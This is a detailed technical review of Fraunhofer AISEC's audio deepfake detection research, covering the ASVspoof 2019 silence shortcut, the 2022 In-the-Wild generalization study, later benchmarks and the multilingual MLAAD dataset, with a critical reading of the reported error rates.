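# Fraunhofer AISEC's research on audio deepfake detection: the 2022 generalization study, MLAAD and Deepfake-Total

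## What audio deepfake detectors do and how the Fraunhofer work began

An audio deepfake is speech that a machine has generated or altered to pass as a real person's. Researchers call such clips "spoof" and authentic recordings "bona fide". Audio deepfake detection means telling the two apart automatically, from the sound alone. The field grew out of attempts to protect systems that recognize callers by voice, and it now also serves people who want to know whether a politician really said what they hear in a recording.

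A group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC) near Munich is working on the problem. It is best known for a 2022 paper in which detectors that did well on the standard benchmark failed on deepfakes from the internet. The group has since built MLAAD, a multilingual dataset of synthetic speech, and Deepfake-Total, a public website that scores suspicious recordings. The question of whether a model learns what a dataset is meant to teach it underlies all three projects. Nicolas Müller, the first author of most of the group's papers, has pursued that question since before the deepfake work.

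The computer scientist Claudia Eckert founded Fraunhofer AISEC in 2009 as a project group, and it has been an independent institute since December 2013. It has around 260 staff and close ties to the Technical University of Munich. Its deepfake researchers work in the Cognitive Security Technologies department, where they make fakes to train detectors and test security systems. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes* describes one test in which they cloned a person's voice from a ten-minute recording of a public speech, then used the clone to pass a large German insurer's voice login and get into that person's account.

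Müller joined the institute in 2017 after studying mathematics, computer science and theology, and completed a doctorate under Eckert at the Technical University of Munich in 2022. The dissertation, *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data* (Müller, 2022), examines which errors and attacks corrupt the data that models learn from. Some chapters cover mislabelled pictures in popular image collections and attackers who insert manipulated examples into training sets, and another covers the standard benchmark for audio deepfakes. Fraunhofer AISEC later summarized the problem as "Garbage in, garbage out" in the blog post *How to build suitable datasets for successful detection of audio deepfakes*.

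Since November 2024 Müller has also worked part-time as a research consultant for Resemble AI, a voice-AI company in San Francisco, advising on deepfake detection and model evaluation. His papers from after that date therefore have an author with ties to a company that has a commercial interest in the subject. The 2021 and 2022 papers predate this role.

### How machines make synthetic speech

Most audio deepfakes come from text-to-speech (TTS) software, often set to speak in a chosen person's voice. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) describes TTS as a pipeline with three parts. A front end converts the text into a form that can be read aloud, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts how the speech should sound. For years its output was usually a mel spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at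 each pitch over time, on a scale fitted to human hearing. Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform, the string of numbers that a loudspeaker can play. Many of the newest systems replace the spectrogram with a sequence of discrete audio tokens, which a language model generates one at a time, much as a chatbot generates words.

To imitate a particular person, the system needs a sample of that person's speech. Older methods retrained or adapted the model on that sample. "Zero-shot" cloning, the most common method in current research, leaves the model unchanged and supplies a short sample along with the text.

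Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. An encoder extracts what the source speaker said and removes as much of the speaker's identity as it can. A decoder then generates the same words in the target speaker's voice, which is represented by a list of numbers computed from the target's recordings. The separation is never complete because pitch and timing carry both the message and the speaker's identity, so traces of the source speaker can remain in the output.

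Detectors have a chance because of the final step, the vocoder. A vocoder can copy a natural recording almost perfectly, but in a deepfake it works from an acoustic model's imperfect predictions. According to King, all synthetic waveforms therefore contain telltale artefacts, whether or not a person can hear them.

### From waveform to verdict

A detector converts a waveform into features, which are numbers that describe the sound in a more useful form. A classifier, nearly always a neural network, turns the features into a single score for how authentic the clip seems. The user then compares the score with a threshold, counting clips above it as real and clips below it as fake. Müller's dissertation explains that keeping the score and the threshold separate lets users adjust the threshold without retraining the detector. This is useful because a bank and a newsroom, for example, may weigh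 missed fakes against false alarms differently.

Detectors differ most in where the features come from. The oldest approach uses a fixed formula designed by experts to compute a spectrogram or a compressed summary of one. Such features came from work on natural speech, and King suspects that they remain useful because nobody has fitted them to the quirks of particular fakes.

Raw-waveform models take the audio samples directly, rather than features computed with a fixed formula. RawNet2, a well-known example, receives 16,000 numbers per second of audio and learns its own filters during training. It can detect details that a spectrogram blurs, but it has to learn everything about speech from the labelled real and fake clips in its training set.

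Self-supervised front ends get around that limit by first learning from large amounts of unlabelled speech. The most prominent is wav2vec 2.0. Its first layers convert the waveform into a sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Training then hides some of the vectors, and the network uses the surrounding sound to pick the right one for each gap from among decoys. Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, replaced the raw-waveform front end of an existing detector with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had learned only from real speech, in 128 languages. They then trained the whole system further on the standard benchmark's real and fake clips, with artificial noise added to the audio. This cut the error rate on two newer test sets by almost 90 percent relative to the original detector. Some of the gain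 came from the noise and from an extra layer that they added, so the figure overstates the effect of wav2vec 2.0 by itself. The approach became common in later detectors.

### Equal error rate and accuracy

The error rate in question is nearly always the equal error rate (EER). A detector can make two kinds of mistake, and both depend on the threshold *t*:

- the false rejection rate, FRR(*t*), is the share of real clips that score below *t*;
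- the false acceptance rate, FAR(*t*), is the share of fake clips that score at or above *t*.

Raising the threshold lets fewer fakes through but rejects more real speech. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of real speech rejected. A lower EER is better. Random scores give 50 percent, and zero means the scores separate real from fake speech perfectly.

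Suppose a test has 100 real and 100 fake clips. At some threshold, 10 real clips score below it and 10 fakes score above it. Both error rates are 10 percent, so the EER is 10 percent. A stricter threshold might let through only 4 fakes but reject 20 real clips. The EER would still be 10 percent, because it is calculated from the scores and doesn't depend on which threshold the detector uses.

Calculating an EER requires both real and fake clips, because the false rejection rate is measured on real ones. MLAAD contains only fakes, so it isn't enough on its own to calculate an EER. The calculation also uses the correct labels to find the threshold at which the two error rates are equal. A journalist with one suspicious recording can't do that and has to rely on a threshold that somebody chose earlier, using other recordings. If phone audio lowered the scores of real and fake clips by the same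 amount, the EER would not change, but the old threshold would start to flag authentic calls as fake.

Accuracy is the share of clips that a detector labels correctly at a threshold fixed beforehand. Because the threshold is fixed, accuracy is closer to what a user experiences, and it can be measured on a set containing only fakes. However, it is easy to inflate, since a program that always answers "fake" scores 100 percent on such a set.

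### ASVspoof 2019

The standard benchmark comes from ASVspoof, a series of research competitions on protecting automatic speaker verification, which checks a caller's identity by voice. The 2019 edition drew 63 teams and had two parts. "Logical Access", the part relevant here, models an attacker who calls a telephone banking service and feeds synthetic speech directly into the line, without a loudspeaker or microphone. "Physical Access" covers recordings played back to a microphone.

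*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset whose real speech comes from an existing collection of 107 English speakers, recorded in a chamber that absorbs most echoes. The organizers split the speakers into three groups with no overlap and generated fakes for each group.

| Part | Real clips | Fake clips | Systems behind the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,580 | 22,800 | 6 |
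| Development | 2,548 | 22,296 | the same 6 |
| Evaluation | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13, of which 11 are new |

Fakes make up about 90 percent of the evaluation part, so a program that always answers "fake" would be about 90 percent accurate. Its EER would be 50 percent, which is one reason papers on this data report the EER.

The 11 new systems make the evaluation a serious test of whether a detector can detect speech from generators that were not in its training data. However, the real speech in all three parts comes from the same collection and recording setup, so the benchmark contains no out-of-domain test, meaning a test on data from a different source than the training data. Any accidental difference between the real and fake clips is likely to appear in all three parts.

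### The silence shortcut

Machine-learning researchers call such an accidental difference a shortcut when a model can use it. Geirhos and Wichmann (2020) apply the word to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer beyond them. Müller's dissertation gives an example from image recognition. In a 2007 photo collection, the pictures of horses had a photographer's tag in the corner, and a model learned to identify horses by the tag. Formally, a feature *F* allows a shortcut to a label *T* if knowing *F* changes the probability of *T*, so that p(*T*|*F*) ≠ p(*T*), although *F* is unrelated to what *T* means.

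While training detectors on ASVspoof 2019, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues found that real clips had much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the fakes (*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, 2021). This is probably because developers of text-to-speech systems usually cut silence out of their training recordings, since arbitrary pauses make training harder. As a result, the speech these systems generate starts immediately.

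To measure how well the pauses alone could identify fakes, the researchers trained a small neural network using only the length of each clip's opening silence in seconds. It reached an EER of 15.1 percent on the evaluation part. Its EER on the development part was 31.1 percent, because fewer of the fakes there had short pauses. The method also worked on data from the 2021 competition, with EERs of 19.9 percent on the Logical Access clips and 17.4 percent on a separate deepfake set.

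They then trained four full detectors twice, once on the original clips and once on clips with the silence at both ends removed. Three used spectrogram features, and the fourth was RawNet2.

| Detector | Evaluation EER, silence kept | Evaluation EER, silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |

Without the silence, the three spectrogram detectors did worse than the network given only the length of a pause. When the researchers trained the LSTM on the original clips and trimmed only the evaluation clips, its EER rose from 7.4 to 35.3 percent. Giving the spectrogram detectors the length of the silence as an extra input brought no improvement, presumably because they could already extract it from the audio.

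It is harder to say how much of this is due to the *length* of the silence. Recorded silence contains faint room and microphone noise, which a speech generator may fail to imitate, so a detector that uses this noise is relying on legitimate evidence. Trimming removes the noise along with the pause. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the detectors drew much of their power from "either the duration of the silence or the silence itself". Only the one-number network isolates duration. The LSTM result has a further weakness, since a model that was not trained on trimmed audio may perform worse on it simply because it is unfamiliar.

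The paper hardly discusses the scores on the development clips, whose fakes come from the same six systems as the training fakes. After trimming, the CNN still had an EER of only 0.7 percent on these clips, so it had learned to recognize those six systems from the speech itself. But its performance collapsed on the evaluation part, which has 11 new systems, and the benchmark existed to measure how well detectors recognize fakes from new systems.

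According to Müller's dissertation, the ASVspoof organizers confirmed the finding by re-running all of their official baseline detectors with and without the silence. King reports that a later analysis of the 2021 competition found that nearly all the entries relied on artefacts in the non-speech parts of the clips. But a detector could score well without the shortcut. King also cites a 2024 detector that reached a state-of-the-art result on the 2019 benchmark even though its makers had trimmed the silence from its training data.

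The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold back part of the data and test on it, but this doesn't reveal a shortcut that runs through the whole dataset. As Mueller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, such a shortcut improves the test score and so goes unnoticed. This is why the problem was discovered only by chance, two years after the data came out. In his dissertation, Müller proposes inspecting the data directly. For each point in the spectrogram, a program compares the distribution of values across all clips with the distribution within one class, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. A prototype applied to ASVspoof 2019 produced a map that was bright at the start of the clips, where the silence is. However, the method can examine only one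 or two features at a time, and a person still has to decide which differences are legitimate. The other way to find shortcuts is to test a detector on recordings from a different source, which the group did next.

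## The 2022 test of whether detectors generalize

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Müller, Czempin and colleagues trained detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on recordings from the internet. Published detectors were hard to compare at the time because each paper used its own features, clip lengths and training settings, so nobody could tell which of these choices explained a good result. The researchers therefore rebuilt twelve detectors and tested them under the same conditions.

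### Twelve detectors under one protocol

Eight of the twelve take a spectrogram as input, and the other four, including RawNet2, take the raw waveform. The group trained each spectrogram detector on three types of spectrogram, which differ mainly in how they divide up the frequencies:

- logspec is an ordinary spectrogram with evenly spaced frequencies and a logarithmic scale for loudness;
- melspec is the mel spectrogram, which gives less detail at high frequencies;
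- cqtspec uses the constant-Q transform, in which the width of each frequency band is a fixed fraction of its centre frequency, so that low frequencies get the finest detail.

They also trained every detector on both full-length clips and four-second inputs, for a total of 56 configurations. They trained each configuration three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. All training data came from the training and development parts of ASVspoof 2019. The rebuilt detectors' error rates were within about 2 to 4 percentage points of the published ones, and the gap is probably because the group did not tune each detector individually.

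On the benchmark's evaluation part, replacing melspec with cqtspec lowered the EER by 37 percent on average. The average EER was 9.9 percent with full-length input and 18.9 percent with four-second input. Müller and colleagues recommend using both cqtspec and full-length input.

This advice is more useful for the benchmark than for internet audio. On the group's own internet recordings, EER averages about 60 percent for the cqtspec configurations and about 70 percent for the melspec ones, both worse than random scores. The best single result on those recordings came from a detector with four-second input. The silence shortcut may also explain part of the advantage of full-length clips, because the protocol did not include trimming silence and a random four-second excerpt can miss the pause at the start of a clip.

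### How the group made In-the-Wild

For the test on internet audio, the researchers built a dataset called In-the-Wild. They collected 219 public video and audio files openly presented as deepfakes of English-speaking celebrities and politicians, and cut them into short clips totaling 17.2 hours. They then added 20.7 hours of authentic recordings of the same 58 people, such as podcasts and speeches. For a fake Barack Obama speech, for example, they looked for a real one with similar background noise, emotion and duration. Fraunhofer AISEC offers the dataset for evaluating detectors, especially how well they generalize to realistic audio.

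The real and fake clips were not perfectly matched. *Reality Check* (Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) reports that the fake clips averaged 5.2 seconds and the real ones 3.7 seconds. The clips are also not fully independent, since each of the 219 files supplied an average of almost five minutes of fake speech, or more than 50 clips.

Choosing files published as deepfakes makes the labels reliable, but it leaves out fakes made to deceive, such as a cloned voice in a scam call. People who publish a labelled deepfake usually want to entertain or to demonstrate the technology, and they may use different software and recordings than a fraudster would. The dataset also covers only public figures speaking English. Its fakes all date from 2022 or earlier, before cheap commercial voice-cloning services became popular.

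### What happened on internet audio

Every detector did much worse on In-the-Wild. The table gives a selection of the results, with relative increases calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Detector and input | ASVspoof 2019 EER | In-the-Wild EER | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST, raw, full length | 1.2% | 37.2% | 2,900% |
| RawPC, raw, 4 seconds | 3.1% | 52.9% | 1,600% |
| RawNet2, raw, full length | 3.2% | 37.8% | 1,100% |
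| RawNet2, raw, 4 seconds | 4.4% | 33.9% | 680% |
| LCNN, cqtspec, full length | 6.4% | 65.6% | 930% |
| MesoInception, logspec, full length | 10.0% | 37.4% | 270% |
| LCNN, logspec, 4 seconds | 22.3% | 91.1% | 310% |
| LSTM, melspec, 4 seconds | 37.5% | 64.3% | 70% |

RawGAT-ST, the best detector on the benchmark, went from an EER of 1.229 percent there to 37.154 percent on In-the-Wild, a relative increase of about 2,900 percent. The paper reports increases of "up to 1000%", which several of the raw-waveform detectors exceed. Absolute error rates are more informative than relative increases, which are largest for the detectors that started with the fewest errors. RawGAT-ST has the largest relative increase in the table but one of the lowest error rates on In-the-Wild. The best configuration on In-the-Wild, RawNet2 with four-second input, still misjudged about a third of the clips.

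Random guessing gives an EER of 50 percent, and more than 40 of the 56 configurations had a higher one. Müller and colleagues describe the weak detectors as no better than random guessing, but one LCNN did much worse, with an EER of 91 percent. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, it rejects 91 percent of real clips and accepts 91 percent of fakes. Reversing all its classifications would give an EER of 9 percent, so the network separates the two classes well but ranks them in the wrong order. It did so consistently, with a standard deviation of about 2 points over three runs.

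A likely explanation is that detection relies on a shortcut, some feature that goes with fake speech in ASVspoof 2019 but with real speech in In-the-Wild. The paper does not look for such a feature. Reversing the verdicts would not help in practice, because a user cannot know beforehand whether the feature indicates real or fake speech in a new recording.

To test whether more benchmark data would help, the researchers also retrained the four-second RawNet2 on all three parts of ASVspoof 2019, which added about 71,000 clips and 11 new speech generators to its training data. Its EER on In-the-Wild was 33.1 percent, practically the same as before, so the greater variety of fakes did not help this detector generalize. Müller and colleagues attributed this to the real speech in all three parts coming from the same source.

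### Harder or just different?

The 2022 results don't show why the detectors failed. Fakes on the internet might be better made and therefore harder to detect, or they might be no harder but different from the fakes the detectors were trained on. In *Harder or Different?*, Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure the two effects separately.

Let E(A→B) be the EER of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. If D is ASVspoof 2019 and D′ is a new dataset, the performance gap splits into two parts:

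E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)]

The first bracket is the hardness gap, which is large if a detector struggles with the new dataset even after training on it. The second is the difference gap, the error that disappears when the detector trains on data from the new dataset.

The researchers applied this method to four detectors, including one built on wav2vec 2.0 and one built on the speech-recognition model Whisper. They trimmed the silence from all clips, split each dataset into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, and averaged five runs. They first made the benchmark deliberately harder by cutting its clips to a quarter of a second. RawNet2's EER rose by 33.4 points and, by the formula, 30.4 of those points came from hardness, so the method can detect hardness.

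| Detector | Performance gap (points) | Hardness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 78.2 | −1.5 | 79.7 |
| RawNet2 | 40.6 | −6.4 | 47.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |
| Whisper | 31.4 | −0.5 | 31.9 |

The entire gap is due to difference. RawNet2's negative value means that In-the-Wild was easier for the model than ASVspoof 2019 once it had trained on In-the-Wild. By contrast, in an earlier image recognition study that the paper cites, hardness accounted for about 10 points of a 15-point drop in accuracy when classifiers were tested on a new set of pictures.

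The train-test split probably exaggerates the result for In-the-Wild. The paper does not mention keeping speakers or source files separate, and each source file supplied dozens of clips. A detector could therefore have been trained on clips from the same file as a test clip, and classified it by features of the recording instead of signs of fakery. That would make the hardness gap look too small and the difference gap too large. The formula also does not separate differences in the fakes from differences in the real recordings, and In-the-Wild differs in both.

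Müller and colleagues conclude that building larger models, the main trend in the field, may not solve the problem, because extra capacity helps with hard data but not with unfamiliar data. They see more promise in self-supervised models, which had the smallest gaps.

Later experiments support part of this. In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) trained 96 combinations of front end, classifier and training set and tested them on 13 datasets. The average EER varied by less than one point across the four classifiers, by about 8 points across front ends, and by about 9 across training sets, excluding one Chinese set that produced detectors no better than chance. But size does seem to help when the larger model has also learned from large amounts of speech. In *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a wav2vec 2.0 model with 95 million parameters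 had an EER of 4.2 percent on In-the-Wild, and a related model with 2.2 billion parameters had 1.2 percent.

### In-the-Wild today

Error rates on In-the-Wild have fallen sharply since 2022, even for detectors trained on the same data. The wav2vec 2.0 detectors that El Kheir and colleagues trained only on ASVspoof 2019 have EERs of 7.0 to 7.7 percent. The comparable detector in the 2024 study did far worse. That study trimmed the silence and used different training settings, either of which could partly explain the difference.

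Broader training data lowered the error further. Ge and colleagues reached their 1.2 percent after training on 56,000 hours of real speech and 18,000 hours of synthetic or processed speech, none of it from In-the-Wild. In *Real-World Audio Deepfake Detection Using SSL-Based Speech Models and Diverse Training Data*, Schäfer and Neu (2025) tested nine combinations of training sets with several front ends and classifiers. Their best detector, which used a 2-billion-parameter version of wav2vec 2.0, had an EER of 0.73 percent.

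Detectors have improved on other datasets too. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) set up a leaderboard with 14 test sets, on which many detectors had high error rates outside their training domain. In *Teffic-Audio*, the Amphion Team (2026) reported an EER of 1.5 percent over all 14 together, including In-the-Wild, though their training data included the official training parts of some of these benchmarks.

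### Newer fakes from the internet

An EER below 1 percent on In-the-Wild does not mean that the problem is solved. Three newer collections of internet audio are much more difficult:

- Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, gathered it from material that social media users and visitors to a deepfake-checking website had flagged as suspicious, so the fakes did not have to advertise themselves.
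- ML-ITW covers 180 public figures, 14 languages and seven social media platforms. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, included videos labelled as AI-generated and others whose content was clearly out of character for the speaker.
- SocialDF is a 2025 collection made up mainly of Instagram videos, which Schäfer and Steinebach used in their tests.

Researchers have run the same detectors on In-the-Wild and on one of these collections:

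| Test | EER on In-the-Wild | EER on the newer collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, largest model | 1.2% | 27.8% (Deepfake-Eval-2024) |
| Li and colleagues, trained on SpoofCeleb | 3.6% | 27.7% (ML-ITW) |
| Li and colleagues, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 7.3% | 49.4% (ML-ITW) |
| Schäfer and Steinebach, wav2vec 2.0 detector | 10.6% | 37.9% (SocialDF) |

Some of these errors come from the way the tests work. Ge and colleagues cut the Deepfake-Eval-2024 recordings into four-second pieces, and some pieces contain no speech. SocialDF labels whole videos, and a video with a fake face can have a genuine soundtrack. Language is another difference, but it can't explain all the errors, because three detectors that Li and colleagues examined more closely still had EERs between 34 and 46 percent on the English part of ML-ITW.

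Training on the new source greatly reduces errors, as expected from the 2024 study. After Ge and colleagues trained their models further on part of Deepfake-Eval-2024, the best one had an EER of 11.9 percent on four-second pieces and 8.3 percent on 50-second pieces. Chandra and colleagues found that even detectors trained on their data were about 18 points less accurate on clips with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes. The best commercial detector in their test was 89 percent accurate, but this figure may be too high because, when they could not trace a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if it sounded implausible and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

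All the EERs in the table also assume the ideal threshold for each test set. Schäfer and Steinebach tested detectors with thresholds set in advance. They used the F1 score, which combines missed clips and false alarms into one number, with 100 percent being the best. For their wav2vec 2.0 detector on In-the-Wild, F1 fell from 91 percent at the ideal threshold to 78 percent at a threshold taken from another dataset, and to 65 percent at a probability threshold of one half.

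### New generators in controlled tests

Detectors do much better when organizers generate the fakes themselves, even with current software. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with fakes from ten recent speech generators. The organizers added compression, noise and music to imitate what happens to audio online. A wav2vec 2.0 detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 42.6 percent. The winning team, which could train on other public data, had 5.1 percent. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes another competition, in which teams could train only on speech clips supplied by the organizers and the test used 26 generators not represented in those clips. The best system had an F1 score of 90.7 percent, averaged over the real and fake classes.

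The most impressive figures come from a company with a commercial interest in them. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report that their detector made three errors on 4,524 clips in an independent test with secret labels. Four open-source detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 were between 48 and 63 percent accurate on the same clips, where guessing would give 50 percent. But all the real speech came from three well-known research collections of people reading aloud, one of which also supplied the real speech in ASVspoof 2019. For a detector that recognizes these collections, this test is much easier than one using unfamiliar recordings.

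New speech generators alone do not seem to be the main obstacle for a well-trained detector. Found recordings cause more trouble, although the comparison is rough because the tests used different detectors. Simulated distortions are only a partial substitute for such recordings. *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* (Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2026) tested detectors on verified deepfakes from cases such as scam advertisements, which In-the-Wild leaves out. The detectors did poorly, and adding noise and compression to their training data helped only modestly.

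Detectors can also misclassify real speech from an unfamiliar source. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a competition entry that caught every fake the participants had made but also flagged 11.25 percent of the organizers' real recordings as fake.

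## How MLAAD is built, tested and used

Broader training data makes detectors more reliable, but most of the available data is in English or Chinese. In *MLAAD*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024) list 15 earlier collections of fake speech. Nine contain only English, five contain only Chinese, and one, WaveFake, contains English and Japanese. Their Multi-Language Audio Anti-Spoofing Dataset (MLAAD) contains only synthetic speech and now covers 54 languages. The group has published a new version every few months since January 2024.

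It isn't clear how much the language of the training data matters by itself. El Kheir and colleagues compared six training sets on 13 test sets. HABLA, which is entirely in Spanish, gave the second-best average, although most of the tests were in other languages. Detectors trained on one of the Chinese sets failed even on Chinese tests, with an average EER of 50.6 percent. El Kheir and colleagues attributed this to the software that made the fakes, not the language. MLAAD's variety of speech generators may therefore be as useful as its variety of languages.

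### From audiobook to fake clip

MLAAD starts from M-AILABS, a public collection of real speech in English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The recordings come from audiobooks and from speeches and interviews of public figures such as Angela Merkel.

Suppose the group adds a German text-to-speech model. It picks 1,000 German recordings from M-AILABS at random, including one of a sentence from an audiobook. The model receives the text of that sentence. If the model can imitate voices, it also receives another recording, chosen at random from the same set, as a voice sample. The output is the same sentence, often in the voice of a different M-AILABS speaker. Models trained on a single speaker have only one voice and need no sample.

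For a language that M-AILABS lacks, such as Thai, the group machine-translates English sentences before generating the fake speech. The fake Thai clips therefore have no real Thai counterparts.

The group saves every clip as an uncompressed file with 22,050 samples per second. A table lists the original recording, language and text for each clip, along with the model's name, architecture and training data. Since version 8, it has also listed the reference voice.

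A small part of the dataset is resynthesized real speech rather than text-to-speech. For each of the eight original languages, the group put 1,000 real recordings through Griffin-Lim, a 1984 method that rebuilds a waveform from a spectrogram. These clips keep the real speaker's words and delivery.

### Eleven versions

| Version | Date | Hours | TTS models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | January 2024 | 63.0 | 21 | 22 |
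| v3 | April 2024 | 163.9 | 54 | 23 |
| v5 | November 2024 | 398.3 | 87 | 38 |
| v8 | October 2025 | 570.3 | 119 | 40 |
| v9 | January 2026 | 687.4 | 140 | 51 |
| v10 | May 2026 | 1,002.9 | 175 | 54 |
| v11 | September 2026 | 1,153.6 | 205 | 54 |

Version 11 of MLAAD has about 534,000 clips, averaging just under eight seconds. The clips were generated by 205 models with 127 architectures, including both commercial systems, such as ElevenLabs, and free ones. Studies that used MLAAD may have used very different versions of it, so the version number matters when comparing their results.

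A detector trained on many older generators can still fail on a new one. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) tested detectors whose training data included fakes from MLAAD and other sources, but none from SoulX-Podcast. On SoulX-Podcast speech with real background sounds, their EERs were 37 to 50 percent. MLAAD v11 includes 1.9 hours of speech from that system.

The languages are very unevenly represented. English makes up a quarter of the hours, and the eight M-AILABS languages together make up 62 percent. Seven languages, including Igbo, Hausa and Croatian, have less than two hours each, which is about what a single model produces from 1,000 sentences. A detector that does well on one of these seven languages may have learned only to recognize one model, rather than to detect fakes in that language generally.

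### Does training on MLAAD help?

Müller and colleagues tested the first version as training data. They trained three detectors (RawGAT-ST, one built on wav2vec 2.0 and one built on Whisper) on four datasets separately: MLAAD v1, ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and FakeOrReal, another English collection. They then tested each trained detector on up to seven other datasets. To discourage shortcuts, they added noise or music to some training clips and compressed others. They ran every configuration five times.

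They measured accuracy instead of EER, partly because two of the test sets, Voc.v and WaveFake, contain only fakes.

The paper concludes that MLAAD and ASVspoof 2019 are complementary, because training on each gave the most accurate detector on four of the eight test sets. The table gives the best result among the three detectors for each training set.

| Test set | Trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Trained on MLAAD v1 | Trained on FakeOrReal or In-the-Wild |
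|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | not tested | 78.0% | 65.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021, Logical Access | not tested | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake set | 91.6% | 75.5% | 77.7% |
| FakeOrReal | 81.1% | 64.4% | 67.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 79.7% | 68.0% | 57.8% |
| MLAAD v1 | 71.8% | not tested | 59.1% |
| Voc.v (fakes only) | 71.6% | 86.7% | 38.9% |
| WaveFake (fakes only) | 51.3% | 97.2% | 70.4% |

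MLAAD and ASVspoof do have four wins each, but three of the eight were on test sets where detectors trained on the other dataset were not tested. The group did not test ASVspoof-trained detectors on ASVspoof 2019 itself or on the 2021 Logical Access set, which it considered too similar. MLAAD won on both, beating FakeOrReal by 0.2 points on the 2021 set. ASVspoof won on MLAAD, where MLAAD-trained detectors were not tested.

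That leaves five direct comparisons. ASVspoof 2019 did better than MLAAD on all three test sets that included real speech, by 12 to 17 points, and MLAAD did better on the two with only fakes. The 2021 deepfake set, one of the three, was hardly neutral because it shares source speech with ASVspoof 2019, as El Kheir and colleagues point out. But ASVspoof 2019 also did better on the other two sets with real speech, FakeOrReal and In-the-Wild.

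MLAAD's two direct wins are hard to interpret, since a program that always answers "fake" would score 100 percent on both sets. Both winning scores came from the Whisper detector, which was only 50 to 54 percent accurate on In-the-Wild, FakeOrReal and the two 2021 sets. A detector that calls nearly everything fake would get about the same scores if those tests used equal numbers of real and fake clips, which the paper does not specify. But the Whisper detector was 71 percent accurate on ASVspoof 2019, so this can't fully explain its results.

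The results also varied widely between runs. On WaveFake, the wav2vec 2.0 detector trained on MLAAD averaged 69.8 percent with a standard deviation of 38 points, so it must have caught nearly all the fakes in some runs and missed most of them in others.

Müller and colleagues also note that only the MLAAD-trained detectors never fell well below 50 percent, which they see as a hint that MLAAD contains fewer harmful shortcuts. However, nearly all the very low scores are on the two datasets without real speech, where a low score may only mean that the detector tends to label audio as real.

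"Complementary" can still mean that detectors trained on the two datasets make different mistakes. The ASVspoof-trained wav2vec 2.0 detector missed about half of WaveFake. Training one detector on both datasets would be the obvious way to test whether adding MLAAD reduces those misses without causing more false alarms, but the experiment did not include this.

It also did not test whether the dataset serves its multilingual purpose. Apart from MLAAD itself, the test sets are all in English, except for some Japanese in WaveFake. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparable multilingual dataset to test against.

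The group has not re-run the experiment since v1, though it expects later versions to do much better. This is plausible because v11 has 18 times as many hours of audio and almost ten times as many models as v1. But the v11 abstract gives the old result next to the new size without identifying the version tested. In *MLAAD*, an article for their employer Resemble AI, Kawa and Müller (2026) similarly present the four-of-eight result alongside v10 and call it the headline, though they mention that the test used "an early snapshot".

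### Shortcuts between two collections

Fraunhofer AISEC's *MLAAD* page instructs users to combine the dataset with M-AILABS, which supplies the real speech. If all the fakes come from one collection and all the real clips from another, a detector can use any difference between the collections as a shortcut, as detectors did with the silences in ASVspoof 2019.

The group makes the clips in a way that removes some of these differences. In the eight original languages, the fakes use sentences from the real recordings, and voice-cloning models copy the voices of M-AILABS speakers. A detector therefore gains little by learning to associate particular words or these speakers' voices with fakes.

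Language is a more serious problem because M-AILABS has no real speech in 46 of MLAAD's 54 languages. A detector trained on all of both collections could label every Thai clip fake and always be right, but it might then flag a real Thai speaker. Users can avoid this by keeping to the eight shared languages, but then they lose most of the language range that makes MLAAD unusual. They could also add real speech from other collections, but this would introduce other differences between the real and fake clips.

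File formats can also reveal which clips are fake. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* describes how a team used this in a competition. All the reference recordings of real speech had 16,000 samples per second, so the team labelled all 1,440 test files with a different rate as fake, without using its detector. Every MLAAD clip has the same sampling rate. If the real recordings have a different one, converting all the audio to a common rate may still leave traces of the difference.

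*Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026) explains that when different people speak in the real and fake parts of a dataset, a detector can learn who is speaking instead of how synthetic speech sounds. This could happen with MLAAD's single-voice models, whose speakers need not appear in M-AILABS.

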